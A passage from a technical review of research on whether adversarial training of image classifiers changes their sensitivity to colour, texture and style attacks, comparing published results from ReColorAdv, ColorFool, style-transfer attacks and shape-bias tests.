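| Adversarial, small distortions of position | 86.2% | 5.1% | 77.1% | 2.9% |

Every row uses the same architecture, so this comparison is much better than the one between VGG16 and Mądry and colleagues' network. It is strong evidence against the increase claim for bounded recolouring. It still supports the persistence claim, because the ℓ∞-trained model lost more than a third of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and more than half on ImageNet-100.

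Under ReColorAdv, both robust CIFAR-10 models kept 63% of their original accuracy, while on ImageNet-100 the ℓ2 model kept 41% and the ℓ∞ model 46%. These results show little sign that ℓ2 training increases reliance on spurious features more than ℓ∞ training, as the linear theory suggests it should. However, ReColorAdv is a poor test of this prediction because it limits the change to each channel much as an ℓ∞ budget does.

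### Why the two attacks disagree

The most likely reason is that ReColorAdv overlaps with the attacks that pixel-based adversarial training defends against, while an arbitrary hue shift mostly doesn't. ReColorAdv's limit of 25 levels is about three times the usual pixel limit of 8, so some of its recolourings fall within the usual limit and the rest are not far outside it.

A hue shift of up to about 5 degrees in either direction keeps the green frog pixel within the pixel budget of 8 levels. Shifts of up to about 17 degrees towards yellow or 23 degrees towards blue keep it within ReColorAdv's limit of 25. The hue wheel has 360 degrees, so only about 3% of random shifts would meet the pixel budget, and about 11% would meet ReColorAdv's limit. A duller pixel can undergo larger hue shifts within the same limits, and a grey one doesn't change at all. In a colourful photograph, however, most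 hue shifts change many pixels far more than the robust model's training did.

ReColorAdv can also change colours in far more ways than two numbers allow. Its grid has 15,625 points, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels. It can shift clearly different colours in different directions, limited mainly by the smoothness penalty. Laidlaw and Feizi found that a second version of the attack, with a finer grid for lightness, sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple. This is closer to a pixel attack than to a tint over the whole picture, and it may explain why the standard model did so badly, since a network that relies on faint patterns is vulnerable to any attack flexible enough to disturb them.

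They also trained a network that converts every image to greyscale before classifying it, so that it can't use hue. ReColorAdv still cut its accuracy from 88.3% to 4.1%, presumably by changing how light or dark the pixels were. A standard model's large drop in accuracy under ReColorAdv is therefore weak evidence that it relies on colour.

The last row of the table also supports the overlap explanation. The model in that row was trained on adversarial images that move parts of the picture slightly, and it was almost as vulnerable to ReColorAdv as the standard model. The protection against recolouring therefore comes from training on pixel changes, not from adversarial training in general. Laidlaw and Feizi give a similar explanation, noting that pixel attacks and ReColorAdv both change pixels in place.

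This remains an inference, because the two tests also used different networks and search methods. A more direct test would gradually widen the colour limit from 8 levels to a full hue shift on one matched pair of networks. If the overlap explanation is right, the robust model's advantage should shrink as the limit widens.

The ReColorAdv results are consistent with robust models relying less on faint patterns, but they do not show that these models rely more on colour instead.

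### Large colour changes on matched networks

*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) provides the matched comparison that the 2018 test lacks. Its attacks on a standard and an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet start with hue alone and then allow more kinds of change. They use gradient search to choose the size of each change and also search for the most damaging order.

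| Changes allowed | Standard: accuracy | Standard: share kept | ℓ∞-trained: accuracy | ℓ∞-trained: share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.1% | 100% | 62.4% | 100% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 67% | 38.1% | 61% |
| Hue, saturation | 45.8% | 60% | 33.9% | 54% |
| Hue, saturation, rotation, brightness | 25.8% | 34% | 14.4% | 23% |
| Hue, saturation, rotation, brightness, contrast | 21.1% | 28% | 9.0% | 14% |

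The hue attack lowered the standard model's accuracy by 25 percentage points and the robust model's by 24, which suggests that the robust model is no more sensitive to hue. However, the robust model started from a lower accuracy, and as a share of original accuracy its loss was larger by a modest 6 points.

The gap is wider when the attacker can also change brightness and contrast and rotate the image. On CIFAR-10, with all five changes applied in random order, the standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 59.7% and the ℓ∞-trained one's from 87.0% to 31.5%. With a larger architecture, WideResNet-34, the standard version kept 46.0% accuracy, while three versions that other groups had trained with different adversarial methods kept between 15.6% and 18.7%.

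Among the colour attacks, these results most strongly support the claim that adversarial training increases sensitivity to visible style, but they don't show that robust models rely more on colour. Rotation isn't a style change, and the effect of each change can't be separated in the combined attacks. Smaller margins may also explain part of the gap between robust and standard models, as with the toy classifier whose hidden weight vanished. The comparison also has no control like Zhang and Zhu's undertrained network.

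The hue search takes ten gradient steps from a random starting point, so it can settle on a moderately damaging hue and miss a worse one elsewhere on the colour wheel. The accuracies under the hue attack are therefore best read as upper limits on the models' accuracy against a thorough search.

Hsiung and colleagues also compared rankings of ten leading robust CIFAR-10 models. A model's rank against pixel attacks poorly predicted its rank against their combined attacks, with correlations of at most 0.38. If more pixel robustness always meant more sensitivity to colour and tone, these correlations should be clearly negative. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, and all ten were robust, so the comparison doesn't show how moving from standard to adversarial training affects this sensitivity.

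*ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) provides another comparison. Its attack, also called ColorFool, first divides a photograph into regions by content. It leaves people unchanged, keeps sky, plants and water within natural-looking colour ranges, and may give everything else, such as walls, any colour. It keeps lightness fixed and makes larger colour changes after each failed attempt.

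On CIFAR-10, ColorFool changed the label given by a standard ResNet-110 in 99.4% of cases. It succeeded in 99.9% of cases against a version defended by adversarial training and a loss function that pushes the classes apart inside the network. Both rates are too close to 100% to show whether the defences made the attack more successful. The older hue and saturation attack succeeded less often on the standard network, so an increase was easier to measure. Its success rate rose from 86.7% to 89.6% with the loss function alone, and to 96.6% with adversarial training added.

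The last step supports the claim of an increase. However, a pixel attack still succeeded half the time against the network with both defences, compared with 56% before the adversarial training, so the training had added little robustness. It is hard to know whether a better-trained network would have shown the same rise.

### Whether people notice

Colour attacks are worth studying only if people still see the same object after the colours change. To support this assumption, Hosseini and Poovendran relied on evidence that people name objects by shape more than by colour, and on example pictures in which the objects are easy to recognise. The assumption is reasonable for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include ships, horses and trucks, but less safe for ImageNet, where lemons and oranges are separate classes.

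Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether people could see the changes. Online participants saw an original and an altered ImageNet-100 photograph for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether the two were the same. The study gathered about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. As a check, some pairs were identical, and participants called only 4.1% of these different. The researchers used the answers to choose attack strengths that were about equally noticeable across several kinds of attack. The ImageNet-100 results above are for the medium strength.

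*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an altered picture looks real on its own. The 346 participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and show that they understood the task. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered by one attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six more images were attention checks. Three of the six attacks changed colours, and 196 of the participants rated those.

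The first was Hosseini and Poovendran's attack, again with 1,000 tries. The second, cAdv, recolours parts of an image using a network built to colour black-and-white pictures. Natural Color Fool recolours each region with colours from a collection of real photographs. The target was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Attack | Success against robust model | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Standard ResNet-50's accuracy on the successful images |
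| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hue and saturation | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 95.3% |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 74.5% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 65.6% |

People noticed all three colour attacks. Fazlija and colleagues would have counted an attack as imperceptible if the average ratings of real and altered images differed by no more than 0.2 points, but the smallest difference among the colour attacks was almost 2 points. Targeting a robust model may have made the edits more obvious, especially for the hue and saturation attack, which applies larger saturation shifts to an image after many attempts have failed.

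Automated scores were a poor substitute for these ratings. A combined ranking from eight image-quality measures put Natural Color Fool first, although people gave its images the lowest ratings. Shamsabadi and colleagues had judged ColorFool's naturalness by a different automated measure, on which its ImageNet pictures scored as high as the originals. Without human ratings, their claim that the colours look natural remains uncertain.

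An obviously tinted photograph can be an adversarial example if the object in it is still recognisable. The SCOOTER participants didn't name the objects, so their ratings can't show whether the altered images kept their labels. The ratings therefore weaken the claim that colour attacks go unnoticed more than they weaken the persistence claim.

### Recent results on newer and older models

The recent SCOOTER experiments also tested a robust model, which dates from 2020. The hue and saturation attack succeeded on only 14.2% of images, compared with roughly 90% of correctly classified images in 2018. Much of the difference may come from the choice of photographs. Fazlija and colleagues used 2,966 clean pictures, each showing a single ImageNet object, and favoured those that the robust model classified most confidently. The persistence claim still holds for these easy images, but the result does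 not show how often the attack would succeed on average photographs.

The last column of the table bears on the increase claim, but it counts only images that had fooled the robust ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.3% of the hue-shifted ones correctly, compared with 98.9% of the original photographs. The attacker had searched for each colour change specifically to fool the robust model, which could explain the standard model's large apparent advantage. A search aimed at the standard model might find just as many images that fool it and not the robust model.

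Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 newer and larger models against visible changes that included random hue and saturation shifts, patterned overlays and artistic renderings. Overall, the attack success rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size and about 3 points for each tenfold increase in training data. The best model, a large version of DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, still misclassified 10.3% of the images it had classified correctly before the changes. These models had not gone through pixel-based adversarial training, so the results show progress on visible changes in general but don't test whether such training increases sensitivity to them.

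In a separate experiment, the same researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50s on photographs overlaid with coloured geometric patterns. This made the networks better at handling new arrangements of the patterns, but not patterns in new colours.

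## Texture and learned-style attacks

A hue and saturation attack can adjust only two numbers per picture. Later attacks borrow from style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the manner of a painting. They can adjust hundreds of numbers that affect colour, contrast and texture together. One of them, which Xu, Tao and colleagues (2021) describe in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation*, cut an adversarially trained ImageNet model to 1.25% accuracy. Both robust and standard models do badly under these attacks, but few experiments ran the same attack on both.

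### Style as channel statistics

An image classifier processes a picture in layers. Each layer has many channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers, called activations, that are high wherever the picture contains the pattern that the channel responds to, such as a green patch or a diagonal edge. In 2017 Huang and Belongie introduced a simple way of changing a picture's style, which alters just two numbers per channel: the mean of the activations and their standard deviation (the square root of the variance). To give picture p the style of picture q, their method replaces each activation B in channel c with

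$$\sigma_c^{q}\,\frac{B-\mu_c^{p}}{\sigma_c^{p}}+\mu_c^{q}$$

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation in each picture. Suppose a channel has activations of 1, 1, 5 and 5 at four positions, so that its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 2. Giving it a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 produces 5, 5, 7 and 7. The high values stay where they were, so the layout of the picture survives, while the overall level and the contrast change. *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* (2020) treats changes of style and lighting in the same way, as shifts in these means and variances.

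Some attacks use a Gram matrix instead. For each pair of channels, it measures how strongly the two are active at the same positions, summed over the whole image. This suits textures, which consist of small patterns that keep occurring together.

Neither definition guarantees that shape stays the same. When Xu and colleagues altered only the means, the changes were mostly in the background and overall colour tone. Altering only the standard deviations affected relative colours and the object's shape. Using statistics from deeper layers also changed outlines, so an attack on channel statistics mainly changes style but can also change shape.

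### Searching for a damaging style

Xu and colleagues use the first few layers of VGG-19, a standard network, as an encoder that turns a picture into activations. A second network, the decoder, turns activations back into a picture. To train it, they pair training images of the same class, give one image the channel statistics of the other, and have the decoder learn to produce a picture with the content of the first and the style of the second.

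The attack encodes a test image and multiplies each channel's mean and standard deviation by factors specific to that channel. It decodes the result, runs the classifier on the new picture, and uses the gradient to adjust the factors to make the classifier do worse. It repeats this many times, with a penalty if re-encoding the picture gives activations that differ from the intended ones. For untargeted attacks, where any wrong label will do, the factors must stay between 1/1.5 and 1.5. Targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label, can use factors up to 2.

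On CIFAR-10 the encoder stops at a layer with 128 channels, so the attacker controls 256 numbers, far fewer than the 3,072 in a pixel attack. The changes to the picture can still be large. On a CIFAR-10 model trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, the most heavily altered pixel value typically changed by about 69 levels out of 255, compared with 8 under PGD.

### How realistic the pictures look

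In the human study, 110 participants saw pairs of ImageNet pictures, an original and an altered version, for three seconds each and chose the more realistic picture in each pair. On average they chose the altered one 41.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the difference.

That average covers eleven attack strengths, from a factor of 1, where the picture only goes through the encoder and decoder, to 1.5. At 1.5, the strength Xu and colleagues use for untargeted attacks, participants chose the altered picture 35.8% of the time. At 1.15, they chose it 49.0% of the time, yet the attack had already cut the ResNet-50's accuracy to 42%, from 78% at a factor of 1. These accuracies are rough, since all of them are multiples of 1/64 and so probably come from 64 images.

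The 41.9% also comes from attacks on an undefended network, and fooling a robust one may take more visible changes. Xu and colleagues did run one comparison on an adversarially trained ImageNet model, in which people chose the style-attacked pictures 40% of the time and the PGD ones 60%. Results for cAdv, a recolouring attack, give another reason not to rely on this kind of test. In a similar three-second comparison in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019), people chose the recoloured picture up to 47.6% of the time. But Fazlija and colleagues' participants rated cAdv pictures made to fool a robust model close to "definitely modified". The three-second comparisons also didn't ask people to name the objects.

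### Robust models under the style attack

Xu and colleagues attacked several adversarially trained models. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. The ImageNet model has extra layers that filter noise from its activations. All figures are accuracies.

| Model | Unaltered | Encoded and decoded only | Pixel attack | Style attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
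| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' method | 77.84% | 77.35% | 41.43% | 7.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.97% | 84.01% | 54.02% | 8.64% |
| ImageNet, targeted attacks | 61.25% | 64.68% | 42.60% | 11.41% |
| ImageNet, untargeted attacks | 61.25% | 64.00% | 12.50% | 1.25% |

The second column of figures is a control. Passing a CIFAR-10 picture through the encoder and decoder changes its most altered pixel value by nearly 50 levels, about six times the usual budget, but lowers the first model's accuracy by only half a percentage point. Large pixel changes alone don't fool these models, so nearly all of the drop in accuracy to 7.05% must come from the search for a damaging style.

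This is good evidence for the persistence claim, assuming that people would still label the pictures correctly. Because the style attacker can make changes many times larger than the pixel attacker's budget allows, the gap between 41.43% and 7.05% shows only that pixel-based training gives little protection against style attacks. The table has no standard model, so it provides no evidence about the increase claim.

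### The comparison with a standard model

Xu and colleagues report in an appendix the comparison relevant to the claim that adversarial training increases sensitivity to visible style. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one on pixel perturbations of up to 8/255, and ran four attacks on 1,000 test images. The hue attack had 100 random tries per image. The texture attack, from Bhattad and colleagues, takes its texture from a random training image.

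| | Standard | Pixel-trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 92.1% | 78.1% |
| Success of style attack | 100% | 94.0% |
| Success of hue shifts | 62.2% | 65.1% |
| Success of texture attack | 100% | 78.8% |
| Success of pixel attack (4/255) | 99.6% | 44.2% |

The style and texture rows could not have supported the increase claim, because both attacks already fool the standard network every time and the robust network can only match it or do better. A weaker attack that fooled the standard network about half the time would have been a fairer test. Still, the drops of 21 points for the texture attack and 6 points for the style attack are both far too large to be chance. Sampling error for the style attack is about 1.5 points either way on 1,000 images. On this evidence, pixel training helped a lot against added texture and slightly against learned styles.

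Only the hue row of the three has room for an increase, and it rises by 2.9 points. With 1,000 images per network, chance alone could produce a gap of about 4 points in either direction, and each kind of training was run only once. Still, the direction agrees with Hsiung and colleagues' ImageNet results, where the robust model lost a slightly larger share of its accuracy to the hue attack.

The difference in clean accuracy could even reverse which network appears more vulnerable to hue shifts. Xu and colleagues don't say whether their success rates exclude images that a network had already mislabelled. If they do, the figures can stand. If every wrong label counts as a success, the robust network has a 21.9% success rate before any attack, and the standard one has 7.9%. Hue shifts would then have fooled the standard network on about 59% of the images it originally got right, and the robust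 network on about 55%. The same correction would slightly increase the robust network's advantage under the style and texture attacks.

Xu and colleagues describe this table inconsistently. In the main text they report a reduction of about 22% for the texture attack and no benefit against hue shifts, which is consistent with the table. In the appendix they reverse this, writing that pixel training has some effect against hue shifts but none against the texture attack. The appendix sentence is almost certainly the mistake, because the reductions they quote there for models trained on other attacks match the columns as labelled. In both places they also say that pixel training doesn't help against their style attack. That is fair in practical terms, since the attack still succeeds 94.0% of the time, but the table does show a small improvement.

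### Why texture and colour edits differ

Bhattad and colleagues found a similar split between texture and colour on ImageNet. Their texture attack picks a similar-looking source picture from the target class and nudges the victim picture's Gram matrices towards the source's. It stops after a few steps, before the result starts to look like a painting. They made all their pictures to fool a standard ResNet-50, then tested them on two ResNet-152 networks, one standard and one adversarially trained.

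On average over four settings, the texture edits fooled the standard ResNet-152 on 16.9% of pictures and the robust one on 4.8%. For the colour edits, the averages were 12.5% and 13.4%, and the robust network did worse in two settings and better in the other two. The standard ResNet-152 may have been at a disadvantage throughout, because the attack targeted a standard network, which it resembles more than the robust one does. But that would apply to both kinds of edit, and only the texture edits fooled the robust network much less often than the standard one.

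This sort of texture attack probably succeeds less often on robust models because it works partly through faint patterns. Bhattad and colleagues describe their texture changes as fine-grained and hard to see, and their colour changes as smooth over large areas. Pixel-based adversarial training would protect against the texture changes but not the colour changes. The same overlap between the attack's changes and those used in training probably explains the ReColorAdv results. If so, the lower success of texture attacks on robust models is weak evidence about whether those models use visible texture, such as a frog's mottled skin.

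The same experiments contain some evidence that standard networks rely on colour. When Bhattad and colleagues put no limits on the colours the recolouring network could use, it often produced colours typical of the target class. Pictures pushed towards "golf cart" took on a green tint, like grass. To get a car classified as a tench, a freshwater fish, the attack turned the grey road blue.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Samples Based on Non-semantic Feature Clusters Substitution* (Zhou, Pei and Zhan, 2022) tested a coarser kind of style transfer on CIFAR-10, giving each picture the style of an image from another class. The altered pictures fooled a standard ResNet-18 95.9% of the time and two adversarially trained networks about 78% of the time. When the attack aimed for a particular class, it succeeded less often on the PGD-trained network (44.3% on average) than on the standard one (64.6%),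 and this held for all ten classes. The attack did not search for faint pixel patterns, and the results count against the claim that adversarial training increases sensitivity to visible style.

I would give this evidence limited weight. In one of the smaller tables, truck styles fool the PGD-trained network more often than the standard one. This is the reverse of the main result for trucks, and the paper doesn't explain it. The style transfer also changed backgrounds more than objects, and Zhou and colleagues used example pictures, not a human study, to show that the objects remain recognisable.

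They also varied how the attack chose its styles, using one classifier trained only on robust features and another trained only on non-robust ones. For ship styles, weighting the robust-feature classifier more heavily lowered the attack's success rate on the standard network from 69.1% to 55.3% and raised it on the PGD-trained network from 24.1% to 26.4%. The shift claim predicts this pattern, but the rise on the PGD-trained network is only 2.3 points, which is weak support.

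*Adversarial Camouflage* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) is perhaps the most vivid demonstration of a style attack. The researchers restyle a chosen part of a picture, for example by adding rust-like stains to a stop sign, then print the result and photograph it again. The network classified the stained sign as a barbershop. Participants judged 80.7% of the digital versions natural, about the same as for a PGD attack at 16/255. Every network they attacked was a standard VGG-19, so the results can't show how a robust model would respond and have no bearing on any of the three claims.

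### Attacks that use generative models

Recent attacks often edit pictures through an image generator, which can change far more than colour and texture. Many of the papers report success against adversarially trained models without testing a matched standard model for comparison. In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025), an older attack that changes visible properties fooled four adversarially trained networks on 20.0% to 38.9% of images. It fooled a ResNet trained to rely on shape 49.6% of the time. These networks have different architectures, so the figures can't isolate the effect of adversarial training, but they give reason not to assume that a shape-trained network is safer from such changes.

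Collins, French and colleagues (2025) come closer to a matched comparison in *NatADiff*. They used several attacks to make images that fool a standard ResNet-50, then tested them on other networks, including an Inception-v3 and an adversarially trained Inception network.

| Attack | What it changes | Errors, standard Inception | Errors, adversarially trained Inception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | 7.6% | 5.8% |
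| Natural Color Fool | Colours | 33.4% | 31.2% |
| DiffAttack | Small edits made through a diffusion model | 47.1% | 43.3% |
| ACA | Content as well as style | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| NatADiff | A new picture with elements of a similar class | 68.3% | 66.8% |

The adversarially trained network makes slightly fewer errors in every row, but its error rate on clean pictures is also 1.8 points lower, so the attacks seem to affect the two networks about equally. Adversarial training gave no useful protection and did no measurable harm, but the comparison is a weak test of either effect. Robust models normally lose accuracy on clean pictures and this one didn't, which suggests that its training was mild. Only the Natural Color Fool row measures the effect of style alone, since ACA and NatADiff can also change what is in the picture.

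The most informative recent experiment is in *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which attacks face-recognition networks that decide whether two photographs show the same person. One attack, BoundStyle, searches the latent space of StyleGAN3, an image generator, for an edit that stops the network from matching the pair. The edits include lighting and skin texture, but also age, pose and the width of the face. A second attack, DiffPrivate, uses a diffusion model. Shapira and colleagues trained one ResNet on BoundStyle edits alone and another on BoundStyle edits plus pixel perturbations of up to 24/255, then measured how many of 216 same-person pairs each still matched.

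| Attack | Accuracy without pixel training | Accuracy with pixel training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BoundStyle, weakest | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| BoundStyle, strongest | 51.9% | 50.7% |
| DiffPrivate, weakest | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| DiffPrivate, strongest | 38.0% | 47.2% |

Pixel training made almost no difference against BoundStyle. The gaps were two or three pairs out of 216, and at the two intermediate strengths they went slightly the other way. Against the strongest DiffPrivate attack, pixel training saved about 20 pairs. Shapira and colleagues explain this by showing that DiffPrivate adds faint pixel patterns alongside its visible edits. JPEG compression and similar filters, which remove such patterns, weaken DiffPrivate considerably but barely affect BoundStyle. DiffPrivate's changes also contain more fine detail. The same split between texture and colour edits thus appears in a different task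 and with newer attacks, which makes the faint-pattern explanation more convincing.

The experiment can't settle whether pixel training increases sensitivity to style, because both networks had also trained on BoundStyle edits, which could have cancelled any increase. Shapira and colleagues did not train a network on pixel perturbations alone, so they point instead to networks trained on small adversarial patches placed on the face. Under the strongest BoundStyle attack, these networks did 4 to 6 points worse than undefended ones on both architectures and both sets of photographs. This hints at an increase, though from a different kind of adversarial training. At that strength, however, human participants matched only 33% of the altered pairs, compared with about 85% of unaltered ones, so the edits had probably changed who the person appeared to be in many cases.

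## Tests with stylised images and conflicting cues

Researchers can test which visible cues a classifier normally uses by giving it pictures whose shape suggests one class and whose texture suggests another. This is a more direct test than a style attack, which shows that a change of colour or texture can fool the classifier but reveals little about the cues it normally uses. The pictures aren't tailored to a particular network, so researchers can test every network on the same set. Robust models classify these pictures by shape far more often than standard models do, although researchers disputed the meaning of this preference in 2025 and 2026.

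### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made the best-known set of such pictures. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles, from 16 broad classes. They used style transfer to give objects the texture of another class. In one example, a standard ResNet-50 labelled the elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 81.4% confidence and a photograph of a cat "tabby cat" with 71.1%. It labelled a picture with the cat's outline and the elephant's skin "Indian elephant", with 63.9% confidence.

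The full set has 1,280 pictures. Human participants saw each one for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for the standard ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. This network's shape bias was about 81%.

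The formula ignores answers that match neither cue, so a high shape bias can mean two different things. Here are three networks with invented results on 1,000 pictures:

| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 200 | 600 | 200 | 25% |
| B | 200 | 100 | 700 | 67% |
| C | 600 | 200 | 200 | 75% |

Network C recognises three times as many shapes as A. Network B recognises no more shapes than A, and its shape bias is high only because it has mostly stopped recognising textures.

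### Removing one cue at a time

Zhang and Zhu avoided this ambiguity by damaging one cue and measuring accuracy. They tested ResNet-18 networks on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 categories, and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 categories. For the stylised test, they repainted each test photograph in the style of a random painting. The stylised columns include only photographs the network had labelled correctly before repainting.

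| Training | Caltech-256, unaltered | Caltech-256, stylised | Tiny ImageNet, unaltered | Tiny ImageNet, stylised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 83.32% | 16.83% | 72.02% | 7.25% |
| Standard, undertrained | 69.04% | 9.75% | 60.35% | 7.16% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, 1/255 | 79.11% | 22.07% | 69.42% | 18.31% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.41% | 19.75% | 54.42% | 18.81% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, 4 | 74.12% | 22.53% | 64.24% | 21.05% |

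All nine of Zhang and Zhu's adversarially trained networks beat the standard one on both stylised sets. The undertrained network did no better than the standard one, so the robust networks' advantage doesn't come from their lower clean accuracy. The advantage also doesn't grow steadily with the perturbation budget, since training at 1/255 helped slightly more than training at 8/255 on Caltech-256. Every network still misclassified more than three quarters of the stylised images, which supports the claim that sensitivity to texture persists after adversarial training.

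Their second test is called saturation, but it has nothing to do with how colourful a picture is. It pushes every pixel value v, on a scale from 0 to 1, towards one end or the other:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{sign}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p} + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

At p = 2 the image is unchanged. Higher values of p push pixels towards black or white, which removes shading and fine texture but keeps the contours. A pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.83 at p = 8 and almost 1 at p = 1,024. As p rose, the robust networks lost much less accuracy than the standard one. When p fell below 2, which pushes every value towards mid-grey, all the networks lost about the same amount of accuracy.

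For the opposite test, Zhang and Zhu cut each picture into a grid of 2 × 2, 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 patches and shuffled them. This breaks up the object's outline but keeps much of its texture. The robust networks lost more accuracy than the standard ones in most comparisons, especially those trained against stronger attacks. No network did well with the 8 × 8 grid, because too little of the picture was left intact.

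### Shape bias in robust ImageNet models

These networks all started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, but Zhang and Zhu didn't test them on ImageNet itself. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, tested three architectures on ImageNet, using an ℓ2 budget of 3. Each cell in the table gives the standard network's result followed by the robust network's. The accuracy rows use only photographs that both networks labelled correctly before the images were altered.

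| Test | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape bias, cue-conflict pictures | 26.4% → 65.3% | 25.1% → 65.6% | 22.2% → 70.4% |
| Accuracy, stylised | 6.3% → 9.1% | 13.7% → 12.5% | 10.7% → 15.6% |
| Accuracy, pure black and white | 20.1% → 35.3% | 43.5% → 44.6% | 17.0% → 53.9% |
| Accuracy, silhouettes | 7.7% → 9.3% | 10.2% → 24.1% | 4.0% → 22.3% |
| Accuracy, shuffled patches | 34.6% → 16.9% | 49.7% → 31.2% | 58.0% → 34.5% |

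Adversarial training raised average shape bias from 24.6% to 67.1%. The robust version of GoogLeNet did slightly worse on stylised pictures, but the results otherwise support Chen and colleagues' statement that the robust networks were consistently better on pictures without their normal texture.

The exact shape-bias figures are somewhat uncertain. Geirhos and colleagues measured 42.9% for a standard AlexNet, 16 percentage points more than Chen and colleagues did on nearly the same pictures. The two groups may have used different copies of the network or grouped its 1,000 labels into 16 classes differently. Still, adversarial training raised AlexNet's shape bias by 39 percentage points within a single experiment.

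### Three simplicity biases

Chen and colleagues also found what they call three simplicity biases in the networks, one of which is smoother filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that a network slides across its input, and smooth filters average out pixel noise. The filters' mean total variation, a measure of roughness, fell from 110.2 to 63.6 in AlexNet and from 36.5 to 22.8 in GoogLeNet, but rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18.4 to 20.0.

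Each channel in a robust network also responds to a narrower range of inputs. On average, a channel responded to 22.4 of the concepts in a labelled picture collection, compared with 26.1 in a standard network.

Adversarially trained networks had more channels that detect colours and textures and fewer that detect whole objects, which seems at first to support the claim that adversarial training increases sensitivity to visible style. In GoogLeNet, the number of colour detectors rose by 102% and texture detectors by 34%, while object detectors fell by 20%.

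But having more texture detectors doesn't mean that a network classifies by texture. Chen and colleagues switched off AlexNet's channels one at a time and counted how many cue-conflict answers changed. In the standard network, switching off a texture detector changed almost twice as many texture answers as shape answers. In the robust network, it changed about equal numbers of each. A detector for stripes or curves can also help detect an outline. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs also had more colour and texture detectors than the standard version, despite its 81% shape bias.

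### Norms, transformers and contrast

Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, tested whether the result depends on the norm or the architecture. They compared three convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small neighbouring areas, with XCiT transformers, which can combine information from distant parts of a picture. These are some of their results for an ℓ2 budget of 3 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which give similar clean accuracy:

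| Model | Unaltered ImageNet | Shape answers, cue conflict | Accuracy, stylised | Accuracy, changed contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, standard | 75.80% | 17.42% | 34.38% | 83.62% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 | 62.83% | 43.98% | 41.75% | 32.12% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | 63.86% | 43.05% | 43.25% | 29.25% |
| XCiT-S12, standard | 81.97% | 25.55% | 57.75% | 98.88% |
| XCiT-S12, ℓ∞ | 72.34% | 46.80% | 48.75% | 47.62% |
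| People | – | 77.55% | 47.12% | 66.09% |

The cue-conflict column appears to give shape answers as a share of all 1,280 pictures, because its figures correspond to whole numbers of pictures. On that reading, ℓ2 training raised ResNet-50's shape answers from 223 to 563. Robust networks are therefore more like network C than network B in the invented example. This doesn't prove that they recognise shapes better, because a network has to give some answer, and it may give the shape answer more often only because the texture influences it less.

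The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms gave almost the same result. The linear theory predicts more reliance on spurious cues under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞. If texture counts as a spurious cue, these results do not show the predicted difference.

After adversarial training, the transformer gave more shape answers, but its accuracy on stylised pictures fell from 57.75% to 48.75%. Part of this drop is a general loss of accuracy, since the transformer kept 88% of its clean accuracy and 84% of its stylised accuracy. The extra loss on stylised pictures is small, and it comes from only one matched pair of transformers. Even so, adversarial training may help with stylised pictures only in convolutional networks.

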